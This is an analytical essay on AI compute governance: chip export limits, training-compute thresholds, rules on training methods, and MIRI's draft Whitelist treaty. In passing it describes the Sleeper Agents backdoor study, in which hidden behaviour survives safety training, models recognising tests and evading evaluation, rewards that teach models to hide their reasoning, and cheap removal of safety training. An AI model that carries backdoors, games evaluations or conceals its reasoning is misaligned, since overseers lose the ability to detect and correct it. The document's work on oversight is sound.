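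BIS also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It did this to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it matched any row of this table, which includes the lower tier of limits that Export Compliance Daily reported.

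| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The A800 has a TPP of 4,992, so the first row covers it. Its area is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04, so the second row covers it too. If Nvidia had divided the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, and would still need a licence. Each of four equal chips would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not need one, but a buyer would need four times as many chips and would lose time passing data between them.

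Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below the new limits.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Licence for China under the 2022 limits? | Yes | No | No |
| Licence for China under the 2023 limits? | Yes | Yes | No |

The revision did make the substitute much slower at arithmetic. The H20 does arithmetic at less than half the speed of the A800 and about 15 percent of the speed of the H100. However, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a finished model generates text. The limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Although the H20 was within the limits, the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the chip, then said in July that it would grant licences, leaving the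 limits unchanged both times.

BIS (2023) set the new limits to take effect on 16 November 2023, about 13 months after it announced the first ones. The agency didn't need another country's consent or a prior public consultation, so even a government that can amend its list alone may leave a known gap open for a year. The new limits were also broader. CSET points out that they covered powerful gaming chips and slower data-centre chips as well as those needed to train the most advanced models.

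### Buying chips and renting them

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy without changing the limits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have chosen the 21,000 limit to fit products already on sale.

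The policy requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment. It also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number that went to customers in the United States. Officials still have a good deal of discretion, so the published numbers alone don't show which chips China can buy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals.

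Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence too, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally train a model on restricted chips in another country.

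BIS (2026) issued a rule in November 2026 to stop companies from using foreign data centres in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considered the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries.

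The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Dividing by 16 gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that peak, a training run would take about 116 days to reach 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the DeepSeek-V3 run. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power for a run of that size in a data centre that stays within the limit. It might rent more by using several unconnected data centres, though splitting a single training run between them would be hard.

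The rule also presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. Chip factories must treat them that way unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has narrowed the ways they can do so. This puts the burden of proof on the companies that have the design information.

### An entry for model weights

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control covered "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

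The entry's numerical threshold would have been harder to apply than the chip limits because no established test can determine the number of training operations from a file of weights, whereas a laboratory can measure a chip's speed. An official who intercepted such a file would need the developer's training records to classify it, much as an inspector needs design records to identify a "specially designed" part.

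The model weights entry was never really tested. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, which industry and allied governments had protested. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026.

### Lists without consensus

BIS had intended its chip controls to become international. In 2022 it committed to replacing them if a multilateral group adopted its own controls, and in 2023 it said it would submit them to the Wassenaar Arrangement. But Russia is a member and can block any change to the arrangement, and after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the members could no longer agree on most substantial updates.

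Some members began to coordinate outside the Arrangement. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, Britain, France, Canada and the United States, among others, added similar national controls on quantum computers and other advanced technology. The United States also eased exports to countries with equivalent rules. The EU's common list had mainly copied what the multilateral groups agreed, but in September 2025 the European Commission added items that those groups had not adopted, including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. That update took effect in November 2025.

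This arrangement avoids the veto, but countries may word their entries differently or adopt them at different times, and states outside the coalition have no duty to follow them. It works for export controls because the coalition includes many of the main suppliers and aims to keep goods from countries outside it. An AI agreement that limits training would need both the United States and China as members, so neither could keep updating the list without the other. If the agreement required consensus for every change, either country could block any update.

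### Thresholds on training runs

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and subjects anyone above it to more scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Laws with training thresholds have since taken effect in the EU and California.

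| | EU AI Act | California's 2025 frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| What it triggers | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. |
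| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months | The state legislature, by passing a new law; a state department must recommend any updates each year from 2027 |

Neither threshold prohibits a training run. If a threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to do extra testing and paperwork but can still release the model. Proposed treaties would ban runs above a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify such a limit. The limits range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the 2025 draft agreement, to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference that shows how little evidence there is for any particular number.

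### Counting operations before training

The main practical advantage of a FLOP threshold is that a developer can estimate the total before the run begins. For each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, a model performs about six operations per active weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The total is therefore roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the estimate of about 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for the same model and more than three times the limit in their draft agreement. An inspector can check the answer against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. None of this requires anyone to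 decide which training technique the developer used.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports thresholds because they can trigger an audit before training starts and because they spare smaller developers the regulatory burden. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute to capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

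One objection to compute thresholds is that training compute measures effort rather than danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". For example, DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open models when it came out, but its training run used only about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold.

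### How quickly a threshold drifts

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of r every year. After t years, a training run at a fixed threshold T achieves what would have taken T × rᵗ FLOP at the start. If r is 3, a run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after four years would match a run at the start that was 3⁴ = 81 times larger, or 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The true rate may be much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the four-year factor would be about 13 million. That rate might not last four years, but the difference matters even over short periods. An ability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years at the lower rate and after less than seven months at the higher one.

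The figures probably differ partly because they measure different things. A developer that can train on a stronger model's outputs may reach an existing level of ability with far less compute than the first developer used, which makes catching up look faster than progress at the frontier. For a ban on dangerous models, the speed of catching up probably matters more, since the ban has to stop later developers as well as the first.

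The rate also affects how fast the parties must be able to amend a threshold. During the EU's three-month objection period, a FLOP limit would drift about 1.3-fold at the lower rate and about 2.8-fold at the higher one. Over the 600 days that the disputed nerve agent amendment took, it would drift about sixfold at the lower rate and about 840-fold at the higher one.

Lowering the threshold works only while regulators can find the computers used for training. *The Closing Window* warns that controlling AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If a dangerous ability needed 10²⁶ FLOP today, it would come within reach of that card after about nine years at the lower rate and two and a half at the higher one. The card's limited memory,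 which this estimate ignores, could delay that further.

Limits on computing might also slow the drift. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need computers to develop and test new algorithms. But many useful ideas need only small experiments, so a limit on large runs probably wouldn't affect much of this work.

### What the count can miss

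A developer can also make a model more capable without adding much to its total training computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building an advanced model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it has already trained, or use far more computation when the model answers questions.

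The EU and California both count post-training computation to some extent. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. But counting it may make little difference, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and adds 1 percent, the total is 9.09 × 10²⁵, still below California's threshold, even though the extra training could have taught the model a dangerous skill.

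Distillation creates a similar gap, because a student model's compute total does not normally include the operations used to train its teacher. The student may have much of the teacher's ability after training with a fraction of the compute.

The legal thresholds don't cover inference, the computation a model uses when it runs, and none of the existing regimes that *Beyond Training* compares attaches duties to it. A company can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, without adding to the training total. A limit on inference would be harder to apply in advance, since the amount depends on what users later ask the model to do.

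### Raising or lowering the number

Governments have usually loosened the limits in export lists as technology improved. The Wassenaar limit for computers rose to 8.0 Weighted TeraFLOPS in 2013, and by 2023 the US limit was 29 and about to rise to 70, according to a comment BIS received on the chip rules. Without such changes, the lists would eventually cover ordinary office equipment.

People disagree about whether compute thresholds for AI training should rise or fall over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the 10²⁶ threshold as one that should rise, so that it affects only a few of the most advanced systems. *The Closing Window* argues that a limit must fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Both are right, because the thresholds serve different purposes. A threshold that selects the largest developers for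 extra scrutiny has to rise as training runs grow, but one that keeps a particular ability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using capability tests to adjust the threshold. For example, a regulator could test models trained just below the threshold and lower it if they showed a dangerous ability. The regulator would still discover the problem only after someone had trained such a model. In the EU, the Commission can partly address such a case by applying the stricter duties to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it judges the model to be as capable as those above that threshold.

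## Rules that require a training method, 2023 to 2026

A compute threshold determines which training runs a rule covers but doesn't restrict how developers train. Since 2023, China and the EU have also made rules on how developers prepare data and make models safe. Such a rule is useful only if someone can check that developers follow it and following it makes models safer. Older rules on destroying chemical weapons and encrypting government data show that a rule can meet the first condition but not the second.

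### Destroying chemical weapons by any method but three

The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to destroy their chemical weapons, but each state chooses its own technology, as the OPCW explains. A state can incinerate a nerve agent or neutralise it with other chemicals, and it can cut up empty shells. The treaty bans only three methods: dumping in any body of water, burial on land and burning in open pits. Any method must also meet an outcome rule, quoted in OPCW (2025), that destruction converts the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making weapons.

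Hot water turns mustard gas into thiodiglycol, which is much less poisonous but is itself on Schedule 2 because a chemist can turn it back into mustard gas. To meet the condition, a plant in Pueblo, Colorado, used bacteria to break the thiodiglycol down further.

Inspectors can check that chemical weapons have been destroyed because each state first declares what it has. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires states to declare the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of each storage site and a detailed inventory. Inspectors can then count the containers going in for destruction and have a laboratory analyse the waste. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, but this does not cover any undeclared stocks.

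An AI agreement could copy this design by requiring developers to remove a dangerous ability so that nobody can restore it, while letting them choose the method. Safety training has met that condition poorly. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents.

### Approved encryption and the Dual_EC generator

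US federal agencies must encrypt sensitive data with algorithms from a permitted list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the list and treats data encrypted in any other way as unprotected. Accredited laboratories check products partly with known-answer tests, in which they give the product a key and a message and compare its output with the known correct output. For AES, the main approved cipher, each key and message have exactly one correct output, so a product fails the test if a single bit is wrong.

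Training methods have no known answer of this kind. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, and even identical code can produce slightly different weights on different chips.

A known-answer test also checks only that a product follows the standard, so a product that correctly implements an unsafe standard will pass. In 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding its points. The generator stores a secret number s. It computes the point sQ (the sum of s copies of Q) and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then computes sP, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next value of s.

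In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out that whoever chose P and Q could know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could multiply the output point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the eavesdropper the next secret number and, from it, all later output. The generator withholds 16 bits of each coordinate, so the eavesdropper has to try about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

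NIST did not advise against the generator until September 2013, after the *New York Times* reported that leaked memos appeared to confirm that the National Security Agency had engineered the weakness. The validation rules had made the weakness harder to avoid, because although the standard described how a company could generate its own points, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, learned that they had to use the default ones to pass. A mandatory recipe for safety training could likewise put a hidden fault into every compliant model.

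### China's sampling rules

China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, tell providers to improve the quality of their training data but do not set a standard for it. The country's cybersecurity standards committee supplied figures in February 2024, in a technical document called TC260-003. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets these minimum checks:

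| What the provider checks | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by keyword filters and classifiers | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
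| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |

Acceptable material contains none of 31 listed risks, which include discrimination, breaches of privacy and attacks on "core socialist values". Another country would choose different risks but could use the same kind of sampling.

The manual check is statistically sound for what it measures. It allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. If 5 percent of the data were bad, the sample would contain 200 bad items on average, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 14. Only about one sample in 500 would then contain 160 or fewer. This is true however large the full dataset is.

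The check is much less useful for rare material. A set of a billion documents would almost certainly pass even if 3 percent of them, or 30 million, were bad. That may be tolerable for rude language, but a few hundred documents on making nerve agents could matter a great deal, and a sample of 4,000 would probably contain none of them. The provider may also run the checks itself or hire a third party, so a regulator has to trust that the sample was random.

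The two refusal tests work better together because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. They are outcome rules, and they give the regulator some protection if the data checks miss something.

The document also comes close to requiring a training method. During training, developers must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. In reinforcement learning, a developer might do this by setting the reward to q + w × s, where q scores usefulness, s scores safety and w is the weight on safety. The document doesn't set a value for w, so an inspector could confirm that the reward includes a safety score but would have little basis for calling its weight too small.

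### Europe's list of examples

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a looser approach. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The aim stated in its safety chapter is that developers of the most advanced models must adopt "appropriate" safety measures that hold up against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its examples include filtering training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages.

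A developer can use a new method without waiting for anyone to amend the list, so the Code should stay useful as methods change. But an auditor has to decide which measures are appropriate. The company's experts will say that its measures are, and others may disagree, much as expert witnesses in American drug prosecutions disagree about whether two molecules are "substantially similar".

The copyright chapter is more exact. It requires signatories to use web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs may not collect. An inspector could test this by setting up a website and watching which pages the crawler collects. The drafters could be precise because internet engineers had already written a technical standard for the file. However, a crawler that obeys robots.txt can still collect a pirated copy of a book from a site that allows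 crawling.

### The American commitment

The United States has mostly left methods to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. None specifies a training method, but the first includes an outcome rule that models must not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

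Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Each company designs its own controls, so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcement, though Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually include training methods.

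The government also has a framework for vetting advanced models before their release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers training methods.

Congress has been at an impasse over AI legislation. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and training details on request. The bill would not require a particular training method, but an inspector enforcing a list of prohibited and required techniques would need much the same information.

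### Bans on training for a stated purpose

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) took the opposite approach and would have made some training a crime. As introduced, it would have banned knowingly training AI to do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide or homicide, providing emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being. Each violation would have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. People harmed by a violation could have sued for their losses or for a fixed $150,000, and a court could have ordered the developer to retrain the model.

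The bill defined "train" so broadly that switching methods would not have helped a developer avoid it. Teaching an AI system with "sets of data and other information" covers pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition also included developing a large language model knowing that it would be used to teach another system, which would cover the teacher model in distillation.

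It was hard to prove what a developer had trained its model to do. A company that trains a chatbot to be friendly and helpful will probably produce one that comforts upset users, whether or not it meant to. Under a narrow reading of the bill, the company is guilty only if it trained the chatbot for that purpose. TACIR (2026), the state's commission on intergovernmental relations, describes the bill more broadly, as covering training "in such a way as might cause" one of several harms. That reading could make almost any general-purpose chatbot illegal.

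The National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot. The drafters had tried to exempt customer service bots and video game characters, but they put those exemptions in the definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot". The offence applied to all "artificial intelligence", so it seems to have still covered those products.

Both chambers amended the bill on 23 April 2026. The version that became law in May only orders TACIR to study AI and report by 31 January 2027, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Twelve other states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that these laws focus on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors and responding to crises. A regulator can check much of that by using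 the chatbot, without knowing how the company trained it.

Britain passed a much narrower ban in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. Its section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply "a thing" for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. *Online Safety*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the offence is aimed partly at AI models optimised for this purpose.

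The British offence also applies whatever the training method, but it is less likely to cover harmless products because the purpose it bans is almost never lawful. The main exception is testing, for which ministers can authorise organisations to hold such tools. The offence probably does not cover a general-purpose image model that can produce illegal images if nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. Courts have not yet shown how they will infer a developer's purpose, because the official text still marked the section as not in force in July 2026.

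### Limiting code to 5 percent of training data

Scher proposes limiting computer code to an illustrative 5 percent of a model's training tokens to prevent the development of models that could automate AI research. The limit would apply regardless of purpose. Scher suggests that inspectors first identify the training data and then classify it as code or non-code.

An inspector would need a definition of code. A file of Python instructions clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether web page formatting, spreadsheet formulas, or mathematical proofs written for a proof-checking program do. Some documents also mix code with prose, as a textbook chapter may contain ten lines of code and twenty pages of explanation. Defining code as anything a computer can run would be too broad, because the programming language PHP prints any text outside its special markers, which makes the text of *Hamlet*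 a valid PHP program. A list of programming languages would be more exact, but a developer could have an AI model translate its code into an unlisted language.

The word "percent" leaves almost as much room. Several ordinary engineering choices change the count or its meaning:

| What the rule leaves open | What a developer could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How to split text into tokens | Split code into a third fewer tokens than before | Code falls from 7 percent of the total to 4.8 percent |
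| Whether repetition counts | Train three times on the code and once on everything else | Code is 2 percent of the files but 5.8 percent of the training |
| Whether all tokens count equally | Give code tokens ten times the normal weight | Code is 5 percent of the tokens but has about 34 percent of the total weight |
| Whether each stage has its own limit | Pre-train on 14.8 trillion tokens without code, then add 50 billion tokens of coding exercises | Code is 0.3 percent of the total |

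A drafter could close each of these gaps with another sentence, for example by counting characters and applying the limit to every stage. The limit would still allow a large model to train on a lot of code. Five percent of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens is 740 billion. In 2023, Meta made most of its Code Llama programming models by training an existing model on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code. For the largest runs, a cap on total code would matter more than the percentage.

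The inspector should draw the sample, because a developer that draws its own can leave out whatever it likes. The sample need not be large. With 4,000 random passages of equal length, the standard error at 5 percent is only about a third of a percentage point. Mistakes in classification are likely to matter more. If the true share of code is p, and the classifier misses a fraction m of the code and wrongly flags a fraction f of the other text, the measured share is

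q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a developer uses exactly 5 percent code, and the classifier misses 10 percent of it and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The measured share is 6.4 percent, so a compliant developer appears to break the rule. Suppose another developer uses 8 percent code but disguises enough of it that the classifier misses 40 percent, and the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. The measured share is 4.9 percent, and the developer passes. An inspector who knows both error rates can correct for them, but disguising code raises the miss rate without the inspector's knowledge. The inspector also needs proof that the model was trained on the data the developer presents, and the tools for that are not ready.

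A limit on code in training data could fail to achieve its aim even if the code were counted perfectly. A developer could have an older model rewrite millions of programs as step-by-step instructions in English, which would teach similar logic without containing any code. The developer could also build a model that plans AI experiments and leaves the programming to an existing system. The limit would still weaken models that people use for harmless programming.

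These problems are the reason to combine the limit with a ceiling on test scores for AI research. A high score would show that a model is good at AI research even though its developer met the data rule. A low score would be less informative, because models are getting better at recognizing tests and, as Scher notes, evaluators lack methods that are robust to this. Scher concludes that scores can only indicate a need for further investigation. The 5 percent rule may still be worth having, since evading it takes work and leaves records that an inspector or a whistleblower might find, but it would be a mistake to treat compliance as evidence that a model can't do AI research.

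### Whether a minimum method is better than none

The same problem affects rules that require safety training. An auditor may be able to confirm from code and records that a developer used a method, but not that the method worked. For example, in the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which a model is trained on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide it better.

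An auditor of those models would have found three standard safety methods in the training records. The experiment shows that using a method is weak evidence that it worked. It doesn't show how often the behaviour arises in normal training, because the researchers had planted it. Testing the finished model may not reveal whether a method worked either. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even if inspectors can be certain that they are testing the right model.

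This objection applies less to encryption rules. Known-answer tests don't show that AES is secure, but cryptographers have publicly tried to break it for more than 25 years, and a product that implements it correctly benefits from that work. Evidence about a safety training method transfers less well, because a method that worked on one model may fail on a more capable one.

Supporters of a minimum can reply that imperfect methods still reduce risk. Scher similarly writes that filtering data, removing knowledge from a trained model and training models to refuse requests all have serious robustness problems but may still add value. Requiring a method would also make it harder for a hurried developer to skip safety training, because an auditor would notice.

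This reply is right if people do not take compliance as proof of safety. Suppose the required method removes a fraction e of the harm a model would otherwise cause, but official approval leads people to use the model k times as much in risky settings. Total harm is then multiplied by k(1 − e), so the rule reduces harm only if k is less than 1/(1 − e). If the method halves the harm, the rule helps if risky use less than doubles. If the method removes only 10 percent, an increase of about 11 percent in risky use cancels the benefit. Nobody has reliable values for e or k. Drafters can limit the danger by requiring the method before a model is released, but not letting compliance protect the developer from further tests or liability.

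A required method can also interfere with another safeguard. China's document requires developers to make the safety of generated content a main measure of quality during training. Some models show users their chain of thought, which could count as generated content. A developer that rewarded safe-looking reasoning to comply would break a rule against rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, and might teach its model to hide what it was doing.

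## The draft agreement with a list of permitted techniques, 2025

A permitted list restricts developers more than a required method does, because it forbids every unapproved technique. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drafted an agreement that would create such a list, the AI Technique Whitelist, for medium-sized training runs. They describe how the Whitelist would operate but propose no entries for it.

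The agreement aims to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the other articles restrict things that people can count or read, such as chips, training runs and code. The drafters offer the text as an example for governments to negotiate over, and they call its numbers guesses.

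### The limits on training

| Total computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs approval for each run and may use only techniques on the Whitelist |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The drafters chose 10²² FLOP partly because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Models trained with 10²² FLOP have also seemed harmless so far.

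The draft agreement lets an owner keep up to sixteen H100s' worth of computing power outside a monitored facility. At the speed the drafters assume, a cluster of that size could finish a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP in about 37 days. The run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

The separate limit on post-training is for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, so the draft limits how much anyone can change them. It counts all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

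The draft has no rule for adding up the compute used in successive runs on the same model. A developer could divide a job of 5 × 10²² FLOP into six sessions of about 8 × 10²¹, save the model after each, and argue that none needed approval. An inspector could reply that the six sessions are one run, since the draft defines a run as "any computational process" that optimises the weights. The draft explicitly forbids splitting up chips to avoid monitoring, and a similar sentence about runs would resolve this dispute.

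### How a run gets approved

Under Article IV, before a training run above 10²² FLOP starts on its territory, a government must report it to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's technical staff. The report must contain all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. CTB staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records their access. The CTB can refuse the run if the developer does not give them enough access.

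American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the training site. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must also verify that the code uses only techniques on the Whitelist. During the run, the CTB can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can pause the run if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

Engineers often adjust a long training run partway through, for example when it becomes unstable. The draft therefore has the CTB approve "a set of small modifications" in advance for each run, though it does not define "small". The developer reports any of these modifications that it makes.

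The Whitelist was a late addition to MIRI's proposal, which grew out of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That treaty has the same FLOP limits but no list of techniques. Its *Article IV* lets a training run go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. Under the November draft, a run cannot start until the inspectors approve it, so an overworked office would delay harmless runs but could not let a dangerous one through by missing a deadline.

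The CTB can also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. An exception may allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP or mean that a smaller run is normally approved. It is unclear whether an exception also frees the developer from the Whitelist, which applies to every run above 10²² FLOP.

The November draft does not define "technique". Article II describes the Whitelist only as a list of approved "methods and techniques". It separately defines "methods used to create frontier models", which include architectures, optimisers, ways of splitting text into tokens, data curation and ways of dividing work between chips. Prompting doesn't count, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The website treaty has the same definition in its *Article II*, and its ban on research relies on it. No later article in the November draft uses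 the defined term, so it is unclear whether each of these methods needs its own Whitelist entry. If so, a developer would need approval for a new way of filtering web pages as well as for a new training algorithm.

### Two versions of the research ban

The Whitelist would not stop anyone from inventing a new technique, because small experiments need no approval. Scher cites a study of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Article VIII therefore restricts research at any scale. It names four kinds:

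- Improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop it.
- Methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the FLOP limits.
- Advances in making AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

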